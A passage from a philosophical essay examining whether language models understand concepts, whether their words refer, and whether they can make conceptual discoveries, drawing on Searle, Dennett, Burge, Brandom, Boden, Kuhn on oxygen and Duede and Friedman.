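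Reference may still matter. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by the inferences a sentence supports, needs grounding in some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill also include reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They add that we can't determine from a model's training data or objective whether it has the right relations, because that depends on how its internal states are connected. Their argument gives us a reason to examine those internal states, but it doesn't prove that the model understands.

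They also give reasons to doubt the third premise. People's thoughts shaped what they wrote, so text may reveal something about those thoughts, as the moon's movements reveal something about gravity. They cite a model that recovered much of the structure of colour space from text alone, and other work in which language models needed only a few examples to match words to the things they describe. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion although it was never trained on one. This shows that a system can infer more than its data state explicitly, but not how much anyone could infer about inventors from essays about them.

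The first premise is no longer true of many systems, since developers now train models on images as well as text and let them run programs and receive the results. The bear example is also less persuasive now that chatbots give sensible advice about bears, although their training data contain plenty of such advice and the octopus had never come across the subject. A fair repetition of the experiment would need a danger that nobody has written about.

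Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split about evenly on the question.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. His main examples, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) and earlier work, come from Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Termites build tall, ventilated mounds that look a little like Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, but Gaudí had plans and reasons, and termites have neither. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The chick will get more food as a result, but neither it nor natural selection, which produced both behaviours, understands that reason.

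In the early twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and employers wanted people who understood numbers. Turing showed how to break a calculation into steps so simple that a machine could do each one without knowing what a number is.

Critics of AI find the phrase useful because it describes an essay containing good reasons that no one had in mind. On this reading, the system produced the argument about newcomers without understanding it, roughly as termites build a mound.

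Defenders of machine understanding can quote Dennett as readily as critics can, because he also thought that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that competence requires. No neuron understands economics, so an economist's understanding must consist in what billions of uncomprehending neurons do together. If he is right, we can't conclude that a language model lacks understanding because each of its steps is mindless arithmetic, or that Searle's room lacks it because the man inside doesn't understand Chinese.

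It is then more useful to ask which competences a system has. Dennett sorted creatures into four kinds. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and Skinnerian creatures also learn from reward. Popperian creatures test an action on an inner model of the world before they risk it, and Gregorian creatures think with tools that others have made, such as words and arithmetic. A language model doesn't fit neatly into any of these kinds. It handles words from the start, as Gregorian creatures do, but much of its later training works by reward, as Skinnerian learning does. The essay on newcomers shows that it can use the words. To show Popperian competence, it would have to work out what happens under the licensing board before anyone tells it.

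Dennett didn't say exactly how much competence amounts to comprehension, and if comprehension comes in degrees, there may be no exact answer. He worried less about machines taking over than about people overestimating how much their newest AI tools comprehend and giving those tools authority beyond their competence.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's paper is mainly about intentionality, the feature that makes a thought or a sentence about something. It mentions consciousness only once, though the Nonzero essay says the paper never mentions it. The mention comes in passing, when Searle speculates that other kinds of chemistry might produce consciousness. By 2010, he was describing the Chinese Room as proof that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", in a sentence the essay quotes.

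Understanding can seem easy to separate from consciousness, since an economist who is fast asleep still understands Jones's model. Searle's later view, as Nonzero reports it, accommodates such cases by allowing unconscious states to be about something if they could become conscious. The economist could wake up and think the model through. If a language model is never conscious of anything, nothing in it meets this condition. The physicist Roger Penrose similarly argues from ordinary usage that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires some awareness.

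Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, argue that this confuses meaning with the experience of meaning. Their example is the mathematical concept of a group, which they trace to Évariste Galois. Once the concept was defined, it had consequences that no one had thought of, and these held whether or not anyone was conscious of them. They conclude that a system can work with the structure of meaning without experiencing meaning, and that language models do this. They agree with Searle about his original room, however, because they think its rulebook is too primitive to model how concepts are related.

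The example of groups shows that an idea can contain more than anyone has noticed, but not that whatever derives its consequences understands them, since a simple program can derive theorems about groups. Another argument is that human thought and text from language models share statistical patterns that the mathematics of quantum theory describes well. But a model trained on human writing would probably reproduce such patterns whether or not it understood anything.

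The engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas says it is unclear how anyone would tell real understanding from fake, and suggests dropping the idea of fake understanding until someone can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is conscious without understanding language.

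If Searle is right, the essay is no evidence that the system understands the idea, and a correct answer about the licensing board would add none. Any understanding then belongs to the people who wrote the training texts and to the user, if the user follows the argument. If understanding requires consciousness but some programs might be conscious, nobody can tell whether the system understands the idea until there is a way to find out which programs are conscious. If understanding can be unconscious, the answer depends on how well the system handles new cases, and it can be a matter of degree.

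### What imagined cases can settle

Searle and Block each describe a situation in which behaviour is skilled but understanding is missing. If one such situation is possible, behaviour does not entail understanding. Block's case seems to be one, because it is very hard to believe that looking up a stored reply takes any thought. Searle's Chinese Room is less convincing, because the reader has to judge the whole system by the man inside it.

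But neither case shows that a particular language model lacks understanding. A perfect forgery of a banknote is possible, but that doesn't mean the note in someone's wallet is forged, and how much they should worry depends on how many forgeries are around. Blockhead can't exist in any universe like ours, so it hardly weakens good answers as evidence of understanding. A system with a large store of human text and many shallow tricks could exist, and some critics think that language models are exactly that. That possibility does weaken the evidence, though less when the questions are about a case the examiner has just invented.

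Millière and Buckner draw on a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying capacity. Performance is evidence of whether a system has the competence, but further evidence can overturn that conclusion. A model may succeed because the question was in its training data, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the capacity being tested.

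Block's conclusion is a reason to investigate how a model produces its answers. He admits that he can't say much about what intelligent processing would look like, only that it needs a "richness" his machine lacks, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Searle's argument leaves less to investigate. He says that a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to understand, but he doesn't say what those powers are, and a machine couldn't show that it has them by answering questions. Someone who accepts his argument can still question a system to decide how far to trust its next essay.

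## Whether a concept learned from human text is the system's own

Most people who talk about inflation couldn't say how a statistics office measures it, but they are still talking about inflation. A language model learned every word it uses from human writing. When it writes about the depth of a scientific field, it may be using the concept as those people do, or it may only be repeating a word. To tell which, we need to know what lets a person think with a concept they only partly understand.

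### Borrowed concepts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why such a speaker still means different things by the two words. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, which is possible only if his word "beech" refers to beeches. The word refers to them because people have long used it for those trees, and because he defers to experts by using it for whatever tree they call a beech.

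Tyler Burge extended this from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor answers that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief involving a private concept that covers thighs. He then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same past, among people who also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There the man's belief would be true, and it wouldn't be about arthritis. A person's concepts therefore depend partly on how other people use words.

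Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. In their example, Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, so when Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that a model trained on the sentence Luke read may also refer to Peano, since it learned from strings that already had a history of use.

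They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. This is a good answer to the objection that a model has never seen or touched anything. But Izzy has a human mind and so presumably has intentions, while it is in dispute whether a language model has any.

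### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, although her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment. If so, her intention helped to settle what "bat" meant.

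They think deference needs an intention too, so learning a word from a community isn't enough. Saul Kripke, who with Putnam founded this approach to reference, wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor. The intention may be implicit, since children have it without being able to describe it. In Sita's case, the intention consists in her concept of the flying mammal, and not her concept of the equipment, causing her to speak.

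To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model works on numbers that stand for tokens, and claim that it encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. The best reply is that this is true only of the list that enters the first layer. Attention then adjusts the list to fit the context, and the adjusted list affects what the model writes next. That comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves count as an implicit intention.

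They could answer that these states track which words occur together, not flying mammals. But the argument would then depend on whether a model's internal states represent things in the world, rather than on ambiguity, and researchers can investigate that. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that the states do represent things in the world, but leaves open whether models have intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act.

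Millière and Buckner describe two replies from philosophers who reject the first premise. Koch argues that developers build models to continue past usage, so the design takes the place of the intention Kripke required. Pepp drops the requirement of an intention altogether, partly because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily. Her view departs from Putnam's as well as Kripke's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else.

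Even if one of these replies works, it shows only that the system's words refer, which requires very little understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Burge's patient better fits what people usually mean by deferring, because he gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him and concludes that something else must be wrong with his thigh. He probably wouldn't have done so for a stranger. A chatbot that accepts corrections from any confident user isn't deferring to experts in this sense.

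If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the essay on newcomers in science means nothing until somebody reads it. The reader then gives it what they call an ersatz meaning, by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They think people can learn a lot this way, but the concepts would be the reader's.

### Two conditions for having a concept

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. Someone who can think "physics is deep" and "beekeeping is crowded" must be able to think "physics is crowded". If they can't, they have only learned to respond to "physics is deep" as a whole.

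Language models recombine words easily. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which researchers trained models on restricted sets of sentences and tested them on new combinations. Standard models were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, which is the closest equivalent of moving from F to G. They almost always failed to build structures deeper than any in their training sentences, although later researchers attributed part of this failure to flaws in the tests.

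But Evans's condition is about thoughts, and writing "beekeeping is deep" doesn't prove that a system has the thought. The system would also have to work out what the sentence implies. In Jones's sense of depth, beekeepers would have a great deal to learn before they could add anything new, so they would specialise, perhaps in breeding queens or treating mites. A system that instead discusses the dimensions of hives has only combined the words.

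Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), identifies a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess "and", a thinker must find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and to infer each of them from "A and B". These inferences must be compelling because of their form, not because the thinker derived them from something else. The condition for possessing "red" involves experience, so a model trained only on text can't meet it. This obstacle matters less for a concept like the depth of a field, which has no visual appearance.

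It is harder to tell why a model writes A after "A and B". It may do so because of the form of the inference, or because it has often seen those sentences together. Testing it on unfamiliar sentences makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't show what produced the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object even to a model that handled "and" perfectly. An AND-gate in an electronic circuit also gives an output only when both its inputs are on, but it doesn't mean "and". They say this pattern amounts to conjunction only if it connects claims that can be true or false. This is convincing for the gate, which has only that one pattern. But a language model also connects "and" with "but", "unless" and thousands of other words, so it is harder to find a second interpretation that fits all of them.

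Burge's patient applies the word "arthritis" to pain in his thigh, so he fails the kind of condition Peacocke sets for a concept. But Peacocke meant his conditions to describe full mastery, and accepted that people can have thoughts involving a concept they only partly understand. A language model might therefore have a concept in the way the patient does, without the doctor's full mastery of it.

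### Inference and commitment

Robert Brandom's theory, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), is the most favourable to a system that elaborates. In his view, grasping a claim means mastering its role in reasoning: what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives two of the standard examples. Anyone who says that a figure is rectangular is committed to the claim that it is a polygon. Anyone who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to expect a storm, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising.

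The claim that one field is deeper than another has a role of this kind. The claim gives a reason to expect narrower specialists and larger teams in the deeper field. It would be supported by patents that build on an unusually large number of earlier patents, and it rules out the claim that newcomers to that field have less to learn. It also seems to entitle someone to expect older beginners, but in Jones's model the free choice of fields cancels that expectation, as the rising barometer did in the earlier example. A system that draws the inference without knowing what would cancel it has mastered only part of the claim's role.

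Elaboration looks strong on this theory because it consists mostly of consequences, reasons and objections. Other theories treat these as signs of understanding, but for Brandom the ability to handle them is a large part of understanding itself. But he also thinks perception matters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models could fit only "hyper-inferentialism", a version that leaves out perception and that Brandom doesn't hold. Models that also process images could perhaps fit his version.

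He also requires commitment. Asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it if asked. Participants in a conversation keep score of what each person is committed to and whether they are entitled to it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people can keep score of what language models output, but the models don't keep score themselves.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that models follow inferential roles and respond to correction. He calls this norm-sensitivity, and contrasts it with norm-responsibility, which means recognising a claim as one's own and answering for it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The chatbot apologises and gets it right for the rest of the conversation, but it may make the same mistake in the next one. It may also reach one conclusion about a moral dilemma today and the opposite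 one tomorrow, without any pressure to explain the change. Leighton doesn't think written reasoning or a stored memory would solve this, because a system can retrieve a statement without owning it.

Leighton's examples are invented exchanges rather than experiments, and people contradict themselves too. He is also inconsistent about how deep the problem goes. He says it is more than an engineering deficiency, but he limits his conclusion to current systems and describes what they lack as a stable mechanism for keeping commitments. A developer could build a system that records every claim it makes, checks new claims against the record and publishes retractions. If Leighton still denied that the system owned its claims, his remaining reason would be that it isn't aware of itself as making them, and the argument would again be about consciousness.

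The demand for commitment does explain who is responsible for an essay. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's theory to text that states a claim more strongly than the evidence allows. Readers draw further conclusions from the claim, and nobody has to justify it. A user who publishes the essay on newcomers under their own name becomes committed to its claims, including the false one that deeper fields have older beginners.

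### Copied meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are tools for passing on human writing, as books and libraries are, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only derivative meaning, which comes from the human writing behind it. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare because its words trace back to an author who meant them.

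Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain new sentences, which seem to be a problem for it. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another at random. The result might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps had never been written before, but is meaningful. The name comes from one human text and the structure from another. A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It reliably turns intelligible training text into intelligible output, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So even if every sentence in a model's essay is new, its meaning could still be borrowed entirely from human texts.

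Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models respond to intelligibility at all. Suppose a community wrote exactly the same texts in English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that it must be responding to statistical patterns and not to meaning. The example assumes a lot, because people writing about different things would normally produce texts with different patterns. Identical weights also wouldn't show that the outputs mean nothing. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain something that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" while referring to different things.

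Models can apparently introduce new names, which is the more serious problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably no text in the training data used it for him.

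A bibliotechnist could say that the name takes its reference from the surrounding description, whose words all have a human history. One could test this with a mistake. Suppose the system writes that Starlight was born in Paris, although Robespierre was born in Arras. If its later answers about Starlight's schooling, speeches and brother still match Robespierre's life, the name refers to Robespierre and not to whoever best fits the text.

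In a second kind of example, the thing being named is itself new. Suppose a system draws a lopsided tower out of slashes and underscores, and names the leaning stroke "Brindle" and the gap under it "Oss". When asked what happens if Brindle moves one space to the left, it answers that Oss gets narrower, and redraws the tower correctly. No human text could have given "Brindle" this reference, because the stroke did not exist until the system drew it. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do such tasks and did not test how reliably they do them.

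They consider four places where human intentions might still supply the reference:

| Source of the intention | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during training | Models without that training would probably manage the task well enough too |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and its words shouldn't mean something for only one of them |
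| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer |
| The reader | Readers can also make sense of marks that the wind left in sand, which mean nothing |

They find the appeal to the reader the most promising of the four. They suggest that the system intends "Brindle" to name the stroke. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well, including what it would do in other circumstances. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions. This conclusion is modest, and they add that rabbits and spiders also have intentions.

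New names for ideas are less of a problem for bibliotechnism than new names for strokes. If the essay on newcomers coined the term "entry load" for the part of a field's knowledge that beginners have to learn, the term would get its meaning from a definition made up entirely of existing words.

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are better seen as a new way for people to use what others have learned, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, than as intelligent agents. Lederman and Mahowald, discussing Gopnik's earlier statements of this idea, take it to imply that such technologies are not themselves responsible for new ideas or information. The comparison with markets suggests otherwise, because a rising price can reveal a shortage that no single trader knew about, even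 though nobody thinks the market understands it. So an essay might contain something new even if the system that produced it is only a cultural technology.

### What "independent" can mean

People get nearly all their concepts from others. Jones did not invent the concepts of a patent or an income, and Burge's doctor learned about arthritis from teachers and textbooks. If learning a concept from others kept it from being one's own, hardly anyone would have concepts of their own. So we can't judge whether a system's understanding is independent by where it got the concept.

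The doctor and the patient still differ in what they can do with the concept. The doctor can correct the patient, diagnose a case that no textbook describes and notice when a textbook is mistaken, while the patient has to ask an expert. This kind of independence comes in degrees and varies by subject, so a system could be like the doctor on arthritis and like the patient on the economics of science. It doesn't require the system to answer for its claims as a person does, though someone who accepts Brandom's demand for commitment will want that too.

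The best test of whether a concept is the system's own uses a concept that has no experts. Suppose a user invents the term "shortcut" for a theory that reduces what newcomers must learn without reducing what is known in the field. Later the user calls the loss of an old archive a shortcut, because beginners now have less to read. The system can't settle the matter from stored text, and the user, who is the only authority on the word, is misusing it. If the system accepts the new example, it is deferring to the user, but if it objects that an archive isn't a theory and that knowledge has been lost, it has used the concept to correct the person who supplied it.

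## What makes something a conceptual discovery, and whether the discoverer must understand it

A system that refused to call the lost archive a shortcut would have grasped the user's concept, but it wouldn't have discovered anything, because the user invented the concept and the system only applied it. Discovery requires something new, and people use the word for several kinds of novelty.

A person who forms a new concept changes the questions everyone else can ask. For example, chemists could ask how much oxygen a candle uses up only after they had the concept of oxygen. Some other results don't require a new concept. Someone who goes through thousands of patents and reports that inventors start at about 29 has found a fact. Someone who finds a better rule for packing boxes has solved a problem that others posed. Someone who works out that a strict licensing board would make beginners older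 has drawn a consequence from Jones's model.

### Who discovered oxygen

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) describes three men with a claim to have discovered oxygen. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first of them to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. In 1774 the British clergyman Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier, who may have had a hint from Priestley, thought in 1775 that it was ordinary air in a purer state. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

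A standard test helped mislead both men. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and past experience suggested that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so they took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained. Chemists who kept to the usual proportions were assuming that no gas behaved like that.

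Kuhn concludes that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. Priestley collected oxygen first, but his sample was impure, and anyone who bottles air also collects impure oxygen. Lavoisier partly worked out what the gas was, but until his death he believed that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that formed a gas only when it combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists gave up the principle of acidity after 1810 and caloric in the 1860s. Requiring full understanding would therefore date the discovery of oxygen to long after it had become a standard substance, while requiring none would credit people who never noticed the gas.

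Kuhn doesn't try to settle the priority dispute. He thinks a discovery of this kind takes time, so any exact date is arbitrary, and often so is crediting a single person. To learn in one moment both that something exists and what it is, scientists must already have the right concepts, as they did when they looked for elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table.

Unlike Priestley, Lavoisier also had a question that Priestley's gas could answer. The question came from Lavoisier's view that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere, which he had recorded in a sealed note left with the French Academy in 1772.

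### New to whom, and new in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls a surprising and valuable idea P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the idea is P-creative, although Shakespeare had it first. Boden would be less impressed if an adult had been steering the conversation and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas.

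A language model deserves less benefit of the doubt than the girl, because it was almost certainly trained on *Macbeth*. Establishing that an idea is new to the model would require searching its training data, which developers rarely publish. A user who draws a good idea out of a chatbot over ten prompts may also be playing the adult's role.

Boden's second distinction is between three ways an idea can arise. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. They can explore a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thinking such as chess, tonal music or a branch of chemistry, and find something its rules had always allowed. Or they can transform the space by changing its rules, which lets them think something they could not have thought before.

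Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, counts an idea as merely new if the rules that generate familiar ideas could also have generated it. By this test, a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top is merely new even if nobody has written it before, because English grammar already allowed it. Non-Euclidean geometry is more than merely new because it came from dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, the one about parallel lines. Like Priestley, the Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri misinterpreted what he had found. In 1733 he derived many theorems from the denial of that axiom, but he took their strangeness as proof that Euclid was right.

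Elaborating an idea is mostly exploration. The seed idea and ordinary economics supply the rules, and the system looks for what they allow. Its analogies are combinations. It would transform the space those rules define only if it changed an assumption of the seed idea, such as that newcomers have to learn a piece of knowledge before they can use it.

Exploring someone else's idea can still be a discovery, and mathematics has the clearest examples. By Pythagoras's theorem, a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal d with d² = 2. Early Greek mathematicians apparently assumed that any two lengths stand in a ratio of whole numbers. If so, d = p/q for some whole numbers p and q, and we can choose them so that the fraction is in lowest terms. Then:

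p² = 2q²

So p² is even, and p must be even as well. Writing p as 2r gives 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even too. But a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both even is not in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

The proof uses only what its first readers accepted. It was a discovery because it refuted something they believed and forced them to distinguish lengths that have a common measure from lengths that don't. Someone who applies the same theorem to a rectangle of 693 by 1,924 and gets a diagonal of 2,045 has also drawn a consequence, perhaps one nobody had written down before, but it answers no open question and changes nobody's mind.

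The finished text may not show what kind of thinking produced it. An early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Given a triangle with AB = AC, it compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which is the same triangle with its corners listed in a different order. The two share the angle at A, and the sides that meet there match because AB = AC. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. Pappus had given the same proof in the fourth century. According to Boden, he imagined lifting the triangle, turning it over and setting it down in the trace it had left. Boden denies that the program was creative, because it stored triangles as lists of letters and found the proof by brute search.

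Her judgment of the program may be a little harsh, since a modern mathematician could say that swapping B and C is the whole idea. But the program did not identify the swap as interesting, and it would have printed a duller proof if its search had found one first. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thinks that AI can model all three forms of creativity, and regards whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question.

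### Discovery as an achievement

Bergamaschi Ganapini argues in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025) that current AI models cannot make discoveries independently. She considers discovery an epistemic achievement that requires competence and the ability to reflect on oneself. Duede and Friedman call this position cognitivist in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* (2025) and quote two principles from her: a finding counts as someone's discovery only if it is linked to, or expresses, their competence in the field, and only if they have some insight into that competence. A discoverer can show competence by reasoning as experts in the field do, or by explaining afterwards why the finding matters. Other cognitivists add that a discoverer needs general knowledge of the field, not just skill at one task.

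Two cases make it plausible that a discoverer must understand what they find. In 1974 farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck fragments of what turned out to be the Terracotta Army. In 2004 Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, after years of searching rocks in the Canadian Arctic. Most people would say that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and that the farmers found something by chance. The palaeontologists knew what was missing from the fossil record and where to look for it.

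A cognitivist can doubt an AI system on the same grounds, because it is hard to tell whether the system reached its answer through relevant features of the problem or accidental ones, and its stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Duede and Friedman reply that scientists often don't know how they reached their ideas either. They add that this objection makes the question empirical, to be settled separately for each system.

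Duede and Friedman's main counterexample to the competence principle is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed "scruff" on the chart recorder of a radio telescope. She couldn't explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory, but she could see that it differed from the rest of the sky, and she kept collecting data. The scruff came from a pulsar. Duede and Friedman say the principle would deny her the discovery, which they find absurd.

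The example seems less damaging to the principle than they think. The principle requires that a finding express competence, and Bell Burnell knew her recorder well enough to tell an odd trace from ordinary noise, which a visitor to the observatory could not have done. Her case does show that discoverers need not understand what they have found at first, as Lavoisier's caloric had already suggested.

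### Discovery as the closing or opening of a gap

In Duede and Friedman's view, discovery is "the successful spanning of an epistemic gap." A discoverer is anyone, or anything, whose work reveals or bridges such a gap. Work reveals a gap when it uncovers something that existing knowledge, theory and expectations can't accommodate, as Bell Burnell's did. It bridges a gap when it supplies the missing knowledge, theory or method for a well-defined problem, as the search for *Tiktaalik* did.

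Duede and Friedman apply this to two AI cases. In the first, a language model repeatedly rewrote a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, and another program scored each version. After about a million rounds, the system had a new rule that beat the usual ones. In the second, imaginary case, a future version of AlphaFold predicts a protein structure that no human technique could have mapped, and an automated process turns it into a cure for baldness. Duede and Friedman think it would be very odd to say that the structure had been found but not discovered. They are right, but this shows only that a discovery took place, not that AlphaFold was the discoverer.

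They deny that a calculator discovers anything, because it only speeds up work people could in principle do themselves. But people with enough patience could in principle also have run the bin-packing search by hand, so it is hard to distinguish the two cases this way.

The word "successful" raises a more serious difficulty. The farmers' digging also exposed something that accounts of the Qin dynasty could not accommodate. Duede and Friedman exclude the farmers because they exposed it by accident, and include Bell Burnell because she noticed the irregularity and pursued it. But noticing and pursuing are modest cognitive capacities, so the account seems to lower the cognitivist's requirement without removing it. In the bin-packing system, a scoring program that people had written distinguished good rules from bad.

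The essay on newcomers in science doesn't meet even this lower requirement. It reveals no gap, because it contains nothing that economists can't accommodate, and it bridges none, because Jones had already explained the mechanism. The user may have learned a lot, but Duede and Friedman seem to mean gaps in shared knowledge, not in one reader's. Neither the essay's fluency nor proof that the system understood every word would change this. A claim in the essay that the literature has overlooked something wouldn't be enough either, since anyone can make such a claim. The essay's false prediction about older beginners could have led to a discovery, but only if somebody had checked the patents and found that the prediction was wrong.

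Duede and Friedman concede more to the social objection that discoverers need the standing to present their findings to other scientists. They grant that most current AI systems lack this standing, and they don't propose that AI systems should win prizes or count as scientists. But they see standing as a historical accident. Ignaz Semmelweis found that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever, and his colleagues largely rejected the finding. A complete outsider could also make such a discovery, even if nobody listened.

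### Sharing the credit

Some philosophers think that a group makes a discovery and its members earn larger or smaller shares of the credit, so it is a mistake to look for a single discoverer. Duede and Friedman acknowledge this collective-centred view as a possibility. The history of penicillin fits it well. John Burdon-Sanderson observed that bacteria did not grow in the presence of *Penicillium* almost 60 years before Alexander Fleming did, and after Fleming, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and others still had to purify the drug.

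A contribution to a discovery deserves more credit if the discovery would have failed without it and if nobody else could easily have supplied it. Effort and originality also count, as do how directly the work bears on the result and how much the contributor set the direction of the work. None of these is necessary or sufficient. AlphaFold does well on most of them but badly on direction, because people chose the problem. Someone in the group has to interpret the result, but not every member has to, so a system could contribute to a discovery without understanding it.

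A system that writes an essay from a seed idea would often lose credit because another model could have written much the same thing. The user, who typed eleven words, put in little effort but chose the direction. The view gives no weights for these factors, and its defenders accept that people will go on disagreeing about how to divide the credit. It also applies only to discoveries, so it can divide the credit for the packing rule but not for the essay on newcomers, which contains no discovery.

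### Computing surprise and novelty

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want definitions of surprise, novelty and creativity that apply to people and machines alike and that a program could maximise. Surprisal, which Xie and colleagues used to estimate the human share of a text, measures how unlikely some data are. Bayesian surprise measures how much the data change someone's beliefs:

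S = Σ P(h | d) × log₂ [P(h | d) / P(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h that the person is considering, and d is the new information. Suppose an economist assigns a probability of 90 per cent to deeper fields having older beginners and 10 per cent to there being no difference. If Jones's data reverse those probabilities, S is about 2.5 bits. The sentence about deckchairs has a very high surprisal, but its S is zero because it doesn't change her beliefs about inventors.

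This measure improves on counting unusual words, but it has a limit that matters for conceptual discovery. The formula needs a list of hypotheses, and a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the data are. If Priestley was choosing between nitrous oxide, ordinary air and air with less phlogiston, his experiments could only shift probability among those three. The measure suits exploration, but it would miss the step in which somebody adds oxygen to the list.

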